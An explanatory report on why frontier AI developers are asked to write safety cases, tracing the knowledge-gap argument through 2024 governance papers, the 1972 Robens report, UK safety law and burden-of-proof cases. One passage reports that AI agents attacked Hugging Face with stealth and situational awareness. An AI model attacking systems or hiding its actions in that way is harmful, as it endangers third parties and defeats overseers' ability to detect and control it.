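# Why AI developers are asked to write the safety argument: the case from who knows most

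## Who writes a safety case, and the argument for giving the job to the developer

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear power stations, petrochemical plants, railways, military equipment and self-driving cars, normally to help someone decide whether to license, buy or switch on the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries in which safety had long meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole.

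In recent years researchers, government bodies and AI companies have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They generally want the company that trains the model, the frontier developer, to write the case. A leading reason is that the developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does. Economists call this information asymmetry, and this report calls it the knowledge gap.

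Someone could accept that the developer knows most about its product and still deny that it should write the document that clears that product. Getting from the first claim to the second takes several steps of argument.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a maximum yearly probability of some disaster. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, show it has been met. The evidence supports those claims. The scope specifies which system the case covers, in whose hands and under what assumptions. Test results alone are not a safety case, nor is a checklist of good practices, because neither includes an argument that the system is safe enough.

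The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its 2024 statement, *Safety cases at AISI*, took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, uses nearly the same wording. By that definition, a case that nobody outside the company can follow fails, however sound its contents. This matters because the reader usually knows less than the writer.

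Buhl and colleagues use a hypothetical language model to show how the parts fit together. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its developer trained it on web text, tuned it with human feedback and now wants to offer it to anyone with a free online account. The scope records those facts, along with the monitoring system that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also leaves a margin for the model to become more capable after release, through a year of better prompts and tools or through further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

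The objective in the example is that the model stays below a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To show this, the developer uses an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays short of a list of red lines, each of which marks a dangerous capability. The evidence consists of

- a report on how the developer identified the risks,
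- a record of the expert consultation that placed the red lines,
- the results and code of the capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous such as help with a cyberattack,
- a report from outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave,
- and a forecast of how much later enhancements will add to its abilities.

Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, by the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, works out one part in more detail, the claim that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

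Inability arguments suited the models of 2024 but may not suit later ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites those agents' stealth and situational awareness as a sign that inability arguments will likely stop working for the most capable systems. Once they do, a developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the model in check, or that the model reliably refrains from harm. Buhl and colleagues think the evidence for such arguments may have to come from the model's internal workings or its training process, both of which are inside the company.

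### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

Usually the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer checks whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports those claims, and may rerun a few of the tests. Under the default that Buhl and colleagues describe, a system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing, so a weak case counts against the developer.

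In practice, a safety case can go back to its writer for revision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues from the UK institute, describes a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team (people whose task is to attack it). The red team either passes the case on to the decision-maker or returns it with comments, and the decision-maker can also return it. In nuclear licensing, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts. The case may also need revising after release, for example if someone finds a new way to get round the model's safeguards.

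Few companies would have to write a safety case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) refers to a handful of frontier developers and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing severe risks. A safety case applies such a plan to a single system and must also justify the plan itself, including the choice of red lines.

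The possible reviewers are more varied, and some work for the developer. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a structured safety case that goes to several senior managers before training starts, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company's decisions may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

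Outside the companies, the AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to write the safety case. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests leading systems independently before and after deployment. But it may not be able to insist on doing so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, along with independent verification of safety claims.

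Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a US federal bill that Anthropic has drafted. Developers would test their own models and publish the reports, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer. The government could block a model only for a narrow class of catastrophic risks, and only by persuading a federal judge. The summary does not use the term "safety case", but the bill divides the work in much the same way, with the developer giving an account of its own model and others checking it.

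### How advocates put the argument

Two 2024 papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI are among the first explicit statements of the argument for frontier AI. They share three authors, so they are better read as two versions of one position than as independent findings.

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with the main alternative, in which a regulator writes specific rules, such as which tests to run or which training method to use, and checks that developers have followed them. They see no clear answer in general about which is better, but list six conditions under which safety cases are the better choice.

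| Condition | Why it favours a safety case over specific rules |
|---|---|
| Experts have little confidence about which precise actions reduce the risk enough | Rules would probably demand too little or the wrong things, and developers need a reason to invent better practices |
| Rules are slow and difficult to change | Outdated rules lock in poor practice |
| Information asymmetry: developers have much better access to information and expertise than regulators | It is more efficient to make developers find adequate safety practices |
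| The activity carries a high risk | The extra cost to developers is more likely to be worth paying |
| The requirement covers few developers | The cost falls on few firms, and the regulator can review promptly and thoroughly |
| Those developers are well resourced | They can bear the expense and the legal uncertainty |

Buhl and colleagues judge information asymmetry "likely" to hold for frontier AI, for three reasons. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, although several governments have set up institutes to catch up. Developers also have more information about their models and have it earlier. And some of what they know is tacit skill and judgement that people cannot easily write down, so companies may be unable to pass it on even when the law requires them to share information. Buhl and colleagues rate high risk as only "possible", because experts disagree about how dangerous these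 systems are. They conclude that the conditions favour safety cases overall, but they would keep specific rules for the better-understood risks.

Schuett and colleagues address the broader question of how specific AI regulation should be. They recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and leaving developers to work out how to comply. Safety regulators call this goal-based regulation. One of the seven assumptions behind the recommendation is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They write that this gap favours an approach that "shifts the burden to identify and develop adequate safety practices" to the developers, while regulators obtain information from them. One tool they suggest for obtaining it is a safety case before each new frontier release.

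Schuett and colleagues' clearest example is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do through prompting, tools and extra training. The best technique varies between models, sometimes by a lot, so a company's own staff are in a unique position to find it, while a government office writing one testing protocol for everybody would be guessing. They contrast this with early American nuclear regulation. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so the regulators knew more than the industry did and began with concrete rules of their own. Schuett and colleagues say this is certainly not the situation with AI.

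Strictly speaking, both papers give developers the job of finding adequate safety practices. Writing the safety case follows from that job, because a firm that chooses its own methods has to explain why they are enough.

Other advocates have given different reasons for having developers write the safety case. In its 2024 statement, the AI Security Institute argued that because the field moves fast and developers take different approaches to safety, each might build a case suited to its own technology and use. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, from the same institute, thought safety cases would for now be most useful for companies' internal decisions, where the regulator's lack of knowledge matters little. They also said that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case.

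In 2026 the companies added their own reason, which was motivation. OpenAI's September guidelines, according to IT之家, make the senior managers in charge of a training run answerable for its safety case and count it in their performance reviews, so that training teams push safety work forward themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Two months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, notes that the proposal leaves open who would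 enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* places the knowledge gap between the developer and its customers. A business that builds a product on a frontier model buys the model without the controls that surrounded it in the developer's own tests. The paper therefore argues that the developer should supply a safety justification for the model as a component, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do, along with a reliability analysis that lets the buyer judge how much a failure would matter.

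### The five premises

Neither of the 2024 papers lists the premises of the argument from the knowledge gap. The argument needs five, and the reader has to supply some of them.

1. Whoever creates a risk knows most about it. In Britain this line of thought goes back at least to the Robens report of 1972 on safety at work. For AI it covers what a developer learns while training and testing a model, and it is the premise that Buhl and colleagues have in mind when they rate information asymmetry as likely.

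2. The duty to show that the risk is under control should lie with whoever knows most. Buhl and colleagues defend this on grounds of efficiency, since a regulator would have to spend heavily to find out what the developer already knows. The premise is about what someone ought to do, so no fact about who knows what can establish it alone.

3. Having to write the argument brings that knowledge out. Buhl and colleagues expect writing to force hidden assumptions into the open, where the developer's own staff may spot the flaws. They also think that regulators would learn from the cases they receive, even if they had no power to penalise anyone. Without this premise a developer could know everything that matters and still submit a document that conveys very little of it.

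4. The writer's own interest does not spoil the argument. Neither paper asserts this outright. Schuett and colleagues in fact assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, and they conclude that regulators and third parties must watch developers closely. Buhl and colleagues would have different people in the company write, review and stress-test the case, and they suggest that a regulator might also commission a rival "risk case" from a third party. So the premise has to mean that whatever bias the writer brings, these arrangements can contain it.

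5. A reviewer who knows less can still tell a good argument from a bad one. Schuett and colleagues state this as an assumption: judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate is significantly easier than specifying them in advance. Buhl and colleagues attach a condition, that the review body have expertise in both AI and risk assessment, powers to gather information and access to the model itself. Where a regulator lacks the expertise, Schuett and colleagues would let it call on independent specialists, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

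## What the Robens report said about those who create risks

The premise that whoever creates a risk knows most about it seems to have British origins. Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of British workplace safety law from 1961 to 1974, describes a 1972 government report as the accepted source of the thinking behind the modern, goal-based system. The report, *Safety and Health at Work*, is usually called the Robens report after Lord Robens, who chaired the committee that wrote it. In paragraph 28, the committee placed the primary responsibility for reducing accidents and disease at work with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Lord Avebury quoted the same words from the report's summary when he opened a House of Lords debate on it in January 1973, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

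The sentence is about who should act, not whether those who create risks understand them best. Most of the reasons the committee gave for it concern attitudes and bad law. The committee did discuss knowledge in several places, but where it thought that firms knew more than officials, it usually wanted the officials to learn more.

### Apathy and too much law

Barbara Castle, the minister responsible for employment, appointed the committee in May 1970. Robens had worked as a union official, served briefly as Minister of Labour and run the nationalised coal industry. His six colleagues included a law professor, a Conservative MP, a trade unionist and a management consultant. At the time, about 1,000 people a year died at work and half a million were injured. The rate of fatal accidents in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in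 the 1960s. But the committee found no clear trend in deaths within the 1960s, and it suspected that the old approach had stopped working.

Under the old approach, seven inspectorates and many local authorities enforced nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. The committee thought apathy was the most important single reason for accidents. It thought people were apathetic because serious accidents are rare in any one person's working life, and a disease that appears years after exposure is even harder to notice, so people do not learn caution simply from doing the job. If that is right, a factory owner may know the machinery thoroughly and still have little sense of how it will hurt someone. That would weaken the idea that the creator of a risk is the one who understands it.

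The committee thought the law made the apathy worse because it encouraged people to see safety as a set of detailed rules imposed by outsiders. More inspectors could not solve the problem either, because there were hundreds of thousands of workplaces. Avebury told the Lords that there were 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, which is about 310 factories each. Sirrs quotes a Chief Inspector of Factories who wrote in 1970 that permanently stationing an inspector at every works was as unthinkable as making every fifth car on the road a police car.

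Robens's committee wanted firms to regulate themselves partly because there were far too many to watch. That reason applies poorly to frontier AI, which has few enough developers for regulators to work inside their offices, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. A government that could put an inspector in every firm would need another reason to leave the main responsibility for safety to the firms.

The committee's complaint about obsolete rules carries over to AI much more easily. In 1972 Britain still had 1903 regulations on cutting files by hand, and others on a lead-making process that nobody used. Its regulations for chemical works were from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical plant. Parliament and the civil service could not keep so much detail up to date, and the committee expected the task to become more hopeless as technology changed faster. Buhl and colleagues make the same argument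 about AI, and it would hold even if regulators knew as much as developers, because it depends on how quickly a legislature can work.

The committee also had some evidence that existing rules did not address most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 were due to clear breaches of regulations. Most of the accidents involved habits of work, untidy sites and human error, and further regulations would apparently not have helped. The figures don't show whether firms free to make their own arrangements would have prevented the other 220.

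The committee reached what it called its most fundamental conclusion, that there are "severe practical limits" on what outside agencies can achieve through negative regulation, and that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". It still wanted the state to enforce safety. Inspectors would be able to order a firm to fix a fault by a set date without first going to court, and in serious cases to stop the use of a machine or process. A firm that disagreed could appeal to a tribunal assisted by independent technical experts. Anyone who defied a court order backing a prohibition would risk prison.

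### Who was in a position to know

The Robens committee began its chapter on the workplace by asking who was really in a position to influence what happens. Its answer started with the boardroom, which has the money and authority to set the pattern for everybody else. The committee looked much further down for knowledge, to the first-line supervisor, who is "on the spot and in a position to know" whether the safety arrangements work in practice (paragraph 53). It also said that the workers' safety representative has a special expertise, an intimate knowledge of habits and attitudes on the shop floor (paragraph 66).

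So the committee distinguished between directors, who could change things but might not know what was going on, and the people who knew but could not change much. To connect the two, it recommended that one director have direct responsibility for safety, that supervisors answer for what happens in their part of the works, and that employers have a legal duty to consult their workers. It also thought it very important that workers' representatives have contact with government inspectors, which would give a regulator a source of information other than the management.

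A similar difficulty arises with a frontier developer. Advocates say the developer knows most about its model, but that knowledge belongs mainly to the people who trained and tested it, and the executives who approve the safety case may know much less. The committee's phrase "those who work with" the risks covers the people who did the training and testing, but people often leave it out. Even the committee left it out in paragraph 281, which places responsibility simply with those who create the risks.

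The committee does not use the phrase "best placed" in the two chapters that set out its case for self-regulation. The closest phrase is "best equipped", which it used about officials. At Dudgeons Wharf, in London, contractors were demolishing empty oil tanks, and the fire brigade thought the site might come under the Factory Inspectorate. A factory inspector visited, was unsure whether the site fell under the Factories Act or the construction regulations, and asked his superior. Two weeks later, with the legal point still unsettled, there was an explosion. The committee did not blame the explosion on the legal muddle, but it complained that the question under the system had been which regulations applied, when it should have been which experts were best equipped to give advice.

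Robens had been close to a case in which the creator of a risk did not know about it. In October 1966, when he was chairman of the National Coal Board, a colliery spoil heap collapsed onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren. He suggested to a television reporter that nobody could have known about the spring inside the heap. But Sirrs notes in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* that, according to evidence given to the official tribunal, the Board had technology that could have detected it. A representative of the mines inspectorate suggested that nobody had thought of spoil heaps as dangerous before. The Board was certainly better able than the inspectorate to find out about the danger, but that did not mean it knew.

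In a forerunner of the safety case, the committee also proposed that every employer above a certain size, perhaps ten workers, should write down its safety policy, its rules and its arrangements for carrying them out. For firms that had never done this, drawing up the statement "might be a salutary exercise". Company directors would also have to report each year on accidents and on what they had done about them, because having to explain the figures would hold the board's attention. In both cases the benefit would come mostly from the writing. Inspectors could ask to see the safety policy, but nobody would have to approve it, and employers would not be expected to argue that their workplaces were safe.

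### Chemicals and large-scale hazards

The committee wanted less law for ordinary workplaces, but it had quite different ideas about plants that could kill people outside the gates. Firms had begun to store flammable and toxic substances on a scale unforeseen ten years earlier. A valve failed during routine sampling at a propane tank in Feyzin, France, and the explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 70.

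One check on such sites in Britain was planning permission from the local council, where the committee found a knowledge gap much like the one Buhl and colleagues describe. It cited the Aberfan tribunal's remark that a council may be at a considerable disadvantage against a large firm that has more technical expertise and on which the local economy may depend. Many councils could not tell which applications needed an expert's opinion. Very small local authorities licensed huge petroleum installations with little prospect of recruiting qualified staff, while Home Office specialists closely inspected quite small explosives factories.

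The committee did not conclude from this that firms should judge their own safety. It wanted councils to have an explicit duty to consult a new national safety authority whenever they were in doubt. The authority would include a unit of major-hazard specialists, formed around the existing explosives and chemical inspectors. The unit would advise both industrialists and officials, and enforce direct controls, including some licences. The committee also wanted the government to be able to require approval before anyone used a new type of installation for handling flammable or explosive substances.

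It was over toxic chemicals that the committee heard the argument that the maker knows best. Some of those who gave evidence said that the chemical manufacturers' own elaborate research and testing was the best guarantee of safety, and that official screening of every new substance was neither feasible nor desirable. The Medical Research Council, among others, wanted compulsory screening like that for new medicines. The committee took a position between the two. It accepted that nobody could supervise every laboratory, and it thought a comprehensive licensing system would not work. But the chemical industry's own safety council had told it that probably no more than about 30 new substances a year went on to industrial use, and the government could reasonably expect to hear about that many. The committee therefore recommended

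- a general legal duty on manufacturers and importers to make sure, by adequate research and testing, that a new substance is safe in normal use with the recommended precautions,
- a requirement to send basic information about each new substance to the national authority,
- an independent committee of experts to follow up doubtful cases and to advise on exposure limits,
- and powers to ban particular substances, to attach conditions to their use, or to forbid their use without prior approval.

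Makers would have to test a substance whether or not an official ever looked at it, and sending in the information would not relieve them of any other obligation. The expert committee would keep a special watch on substances whose chemical structure suggested a danger to health, rather than screen everything. Robens and his colleagues were willing to begin with voluntary notification to find out what difficulties arose, and they expected the industry to co-operate.

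These paragraphs are a better precedent for frontier AI than paragraph 28. They concern a small number of new products each year, which their makers understand better than the government does and which may do harm that takes years to appear. The committee proposed leaving the responsibility with the maker and having the information sent to the authority as well. The maker had to do the tests and hand over the facts but did not have to write anything like a safety case. Experts who did not work for the maker would decide what to worry about.

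The committee generally objected to licensing. If firms needed a licence for everything, they might come to think that controlling the risk was the licensing authority's job instead of theirs. Licensing also took a lot of staff and could easily become bureaucratic. But the committee made an exception for high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, and for especially dangerous work such as demolition.

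### From the 1974 Act to the safety case

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put the general principle into law. Sirrs thinks historians have much exaggerated the committee's originality, since the idea of one broad Act owed a great deal to proposals the government had circulated in 1967. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by the Scottish judge who investigated the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, describes the Act's requirements. Section 2 obliges employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends a similar duty to other people whom the work may affect. Breaking either duty is a crime, and under section 40 the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Employers also have to write a safety policy, as the committee had wanted, but the Act did not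 require a firm to show in advance that its plant was safe.

In June 1974, as Parliament was completing the Act, a badly designed modification to a chemical plant at Flixborough in eastern England failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable chemical. The resulting explosion killed 28 workers. Two years later, a pesticide process at Seveso, in Italy, released highly toxic substances.

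Cullen contrasts the response to Flixborough and Seveso with the response to an accident in 1862 at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland, where the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. More than 200 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets, and that one specific rule suited every mine. No comparable rule would have dealt with those two later accidents. Major accidents often come from several things going wrong together, and the same combination is unlikely to happen twice, so somebody has to look for the ways each plant could fail.

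The argument about knowledge would fit best here. If the dangers differ from plant to plant, finding them takes detailed knowledge of the particular plant, and the operator has more of that than anyone else. But the reasons Cullen reports for giving operators this job are mostly the older ones. The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which advised the government on plants of this kind, proposed "supervised self-regulation" in its second report in 1979. In Cullen's summary, the committee thought strongly interventionist licensing tended to shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. It was applying Robens's objection to licensing to major hazards, for which Robens had been willing to accept licences.

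Cullen adds that licensing puts a heavy responsibility on the licensing body, which has to invest heavily in expertise. This reason is partly about knowledge, and it is close to the efficiency argument that Buhl and colleagues make for AI.

The regulations that followed in 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator created by the 1974 reforms. The case had to show that the manufacturer had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls in place. The regulator did not formally approve the case, but could keep demanding improvements until satisfied with the information.

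After Piper Alpha, Cullen recommended stricter rules for oil and gas platforms because of the particular hazards offshore, and regulations adopted them in 1992. The regulator now had to formally accept a safety case before the activity could lawfully go ahead. The operator could also be prosecuted for departing from the procedures it had set out in its own case. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". On this account, a safety case shows the regulator that the operator has identified and is managing the significant risks, and it commits the operator to what it has written.

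Cullen thought that the main offshore regulations should set objectives, because very specific rules go out of date, cannot cover every contingency and may weaken the duty holder's own sense of responsibility. But he saw a continuing need for some detailed rules. After the disaster, platforms had to have emergency shutdown valves in specified places, regardless of the operator's own assessment.

There was therefore no single moment when "responsible" turned into "knows best". The most likely explanation is that the second idea came in with the requirement to demonstrate safety. A firm can have a general duty to take care even if it understands its own risks poorly, but requiring it to show that it has found and controlled those risks makes sense only if it has the knowledge or can get it. By 2024, Buhl and colleagues and Schuett and colleagues were giving the developer's superior information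 as a reason in its own right.

Which reason comes first matters in practice. If a government institute came to understand a model as well as its developer did, an argument that rested only on the knowledge gap would lose its force, and the institute might as well write the case. The argument in paragraph 28 would still hold, because the developer would still have created the risk. It would also hold if neither of them understood the model. But paragraph 28 cannot settle who should write the case, because a firm can be fully responsible for a risk while somebody else assesses it.

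People have also drawn quite different lessons from Robens. In 2018 John Payne, an Australian lawyer, told a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into unpaid wages that the Robens committee had found inspection and monitoring inadequate and had moved towards "self-auditing", backed by deterrence. In his follow-up letter, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* (Payne, 2018), he used the report to argue for criminal penalties in extreme cases of wage theft. The passages he quoted support prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, but they also describe it as a slow and ineffective way of correcting most bad conditions.

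### Critics and defenders

Most criticism of Robens concerns the committee's view of employers. The committee wrote that management and workers had "a greater natural identity of interest" over safety than over most other matters. In a 1973 handbook for workers on industrial hazards, Patrick Kinnersly called that idea a dangerous myth that went together with the fiction that most accidents come from carelessness. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later wrote, in a passage Sirrs quotes, that the committee's wish for consensus had given it a distorted, almost "starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement.

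The historian Arthur McIvor reads the emphasis on apathy as blaming the victim. Sirrs traces that reading to Kinnersly and other early critics, including Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, who wrote *Safety or Profit* (1973). He also partly answers this criticism. The committee held managers at least as culpable as workers, because managers set the standard for everybody else, and it told employers who complained of apathy to examine their own attitudes first.

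The objection about interests is harder to answer, and some of the evidence for it is in the committee's report. A factory inspector once told a laundry owner that one of his spin-dryers was defective. The owner moved it to a self-service launderette that he also owned, where the factory laws did not apply, and it very seriously injured two children. He knew about the risk he had created for the launderette's customers, but no rule covered the launderette and he had no reason to care.

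The committee saw the same problem with noise, on a much larger scale. It thought cost and competition made noise a special case, so even an authoritative code of practice would not work quickly enough without legislation behind it. Avebury told the Lords that some 600,000 workers were exposed to noise that could damage their hearing, and that a professor who had studied the subject for 25 years expected matters to get worse despite the new code. The committee's reasoning would apply to other risks too. Self-regulation will be weak wherever firms that spend money on safety are at a competitive disadvantage, and there is no obvious reason why frontier AI would be an exception.

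Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that Robens provided the blueprint for deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s. They also argue that his system depends on every partner doing its part, so it collapses if, for example, budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. Sirrs agrees that the committee's arguments prepared the way for deregulation, but adds that Robens did not entirely condone it and had wanted even stronger legal requirements for major hazards. Any safety case regime is open to the same danger, because companies can still be required to write safety cases after the reviewer has lost the staff to read them.

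Sirrs bases his own criticism on the committee's archives. The Department of Employment, which sponsored the inquiry, set out the faults of the existing system in an early background paper, and the committee accepted that account without question. Six months in, a review of the evidence stressed the Factory Inspectorate's belief that a mass of detailed law might inhibit self-help by industry, and the final report makes much the same point in similar words. The trade unions wanted more detailed regulation and more inspectors, but the committee dismissed their view quite early. It had largely made up its mind by January 1971, eighteen months before publication. Sirrs suggests that the Department and the inspectors had "captured" its thinking.

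If he is right, the idea that detailed rules breed apathy had less independent support than 183 written submissions would suggest. It was largely the inspectors' own view of their work, and it suited an inspectorate that had long preferred persuasion to prosecution. The view could still be right, because the inspectors had seen more workplaces than anybody else. But the committee knew less than the inspectors did, and it seems to have taken their word on this question.

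Robens's defenders can reply that the proposals made good sense at the time. Sirrs, who does not set out to defend them, finds the turn to self-regulation highly convincing from the political and regulatory point of view of 1972. Reported accidents had been rising since 1959 even though the law kept growing. Between five and eight million workers had no statutory protection, and the 1974 Act covered nearly all of them, along with members of the public. The political scientist Graham Wilson argues that the policy became widely acceptable in Britain, in contrast to the United States, because employers and unions negotiated standards together.

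It is much harder to establish whether self-regulation made work safer. A fall in deaths after 1974 would not prove it, because the rate had already fallen by about three-quarters under the system the committee wanted to replace. British industry also changed a great deal in the following decades. The Act did several things at once, and extending the law to millions of people might have saved lives even if self-regulation achieved nothing. The committee accepted that there was no credible way to measure how consulting workers, one of its central proposals, affected day-to-day safety.

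The committee complained that there was too much law. Cullen puts the total at 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations when Robens reported. In May 1994 there were still 28 Acts and 367 sets of regulations, partly because European directives had brought in new ones. An official review concluded that the law was "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented".

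## Controlling a risk, proving it is controlled, and writing the argument

British law gave employers a duty to control risks, and a burden of proof in court, years before it required any of them to write a safety case. Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI usually give the developer all three jobs, but the developer's greater knowledge of its system may not justify all three.

The duty to control a risk is a duty to act, for instance by adding a safeguard or withdrawing a product. The burden of proof determines who loses if safety is still in doubt after all the evidence has been presented. Authorship is the work of choosing the evidence and writing the argument. Premise 2 is that whoever knows most should have to show that the risk is under control, but "show" could mean either carrying the burden of proof or writing the argument.

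### Power, fairness and cheap access to the facts

A developer should have the duty of control because it can change the system by retraining the model, restricting who uses it or switching it off. Even a regulator that understood the model perfectly could only order the developer to take these steps. A developer that understood its model poorly could still take them, though it would need to learn more to do so well.

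Assigning the burden of proof means deciding who should suffer from mistakes. If a regulator has to prove danger, some dangerous systems will go ahead because nobody could prove it in time. If the developer has to prove safety, some harmless systems will be delayed. The people exposed to a dangerous system mostly did not choose the risk and may get nothing in return, whereas the developer chose the activity and expects to profit from it. It therefore seems fairer for the developer to bear the burden of proof, even if the regulator knows just as much.

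Of the three jobs, only writing the argument depends on easier access to the facts. The developer has the training records and employs the people who ran the tests, while an outsider would first have to find out what to ask for. Buhl and colleagues' efficiency argument fits this job best.

One side can write a document while the other has the burden of proof, as happened in the US Supreme Court special education case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). Federal law requires a school district to write an individual plan for each disabled child. Officials in Montgomery County, Maryland, offered Brian Schaffer a place in either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes, so they paid for private school and challenged the plan. After a three-day hearing, the judge called the evidence close, decided that the parents had the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. A federal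 court then put the burden on the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

The Supreme Court gave the burden back to the parents, as the side asking for a change. But the district still writes the plan, and since 2004 it has had to answer a complaint in writing, with its reasons and the options it rejected. So the better-informed side has to explain its decisions, while the other side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The majority thought very few cases would be that close. Safety decisions about frontier AI probably end in real doubt much more often, so it matters more who bears the burden.

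### Facts "peculiarly within" one side's knowledge

Courts normally require whoever makes a claim to prove it. In *Abrath v North Eastern Railway Company* (1883), an English appeal court applied this even to negative claims, so a party whose case is that something is insufficient for its purpose has to prove it. Under that rule, a regulator who thought a developer's safeguards were inadequate would have to prove it.

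Lawyers have long spoken of an exception for facts "peculiarly within" the other side's knowledge. The Schaffers relied on it, and the Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument. The Court accepted that school districts have a natural advantage in information, but said the exception was "far from being universal". Congress had instead addressed that advantage by giving parents the right to see all the school's records on their child and to have an independent expert assess the child, at public expense if they disagree with the school's own assessment. A government could similarly give its own AI institute access to the developer's model and records, and still require the institute to prove danger.

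In England the phrase comes from *R v Turner* (1816), a case under the game laws. Those laws let only people with certain qualifications keep a gun or possess game, and a prosecutor might have had to disprove about ten qualifications. The Court of Appeal reconsidered the phrase in *R v Edwards* (1974), a case about a basement bar in Brixton. On a few nights in October 1972, police saw 323 people enter, mostly after the pubs had closed. The prosecution called no evidence that the owner lacked a licence to sell alcohol. His lawyer argued that the burden of proving a licence passes to the accused only when the facts are peculiarly within his own knowledge, and the police could have checked the public register.

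The judges thought the argument had considerable merit, if that was the rule. But they asked how a court could apply it, whether the judge or the jury would decide who had known what, and whether they would need evidence. Counsel found no case in more than 150 years in which these questions had come up. According to a summary of the judgment, *Regina v Edwards*, the court decided that the burden of proof had moved because of how Parliament wrote the offence. The Act banned selling alcohol without a licence, so a seller had to prove that he had one, whatever the police knew.

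The same reasoning would apply to a law that banned the release of a frontier model without an accepted safety case. The developer would have the burden of proof because it needed permission, and nobody would have to compare its knowledge with the regulator's. That is an advantage, because if the burden depended on knowledge, a developer would gain by pleading ignorance.

Courts still consider who knows most, however. A driver found drunk in charge of a parked car has a defence if there was no likelihood of his driving it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* gives the House of Lords' reason for making him prove this: whether he would drive is "so closely conditioned by his own knowledge" that it is much more appropriate for him to do so. The Estates Gazette reported a similar decision on exceptions to a 1967 Act that requires a licence to fell trees. The landowners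 could easily prove that an exception applied, and the prosecution could hardly ever have proved that none did. In both cases the court required the side better placed to know one narrow fact, such as what a driver intended, to prove it. Whether a trillion-parameter model is safe enough is a much broader question, and the developer may not know the answer either.

### Section 40 and *Davies*

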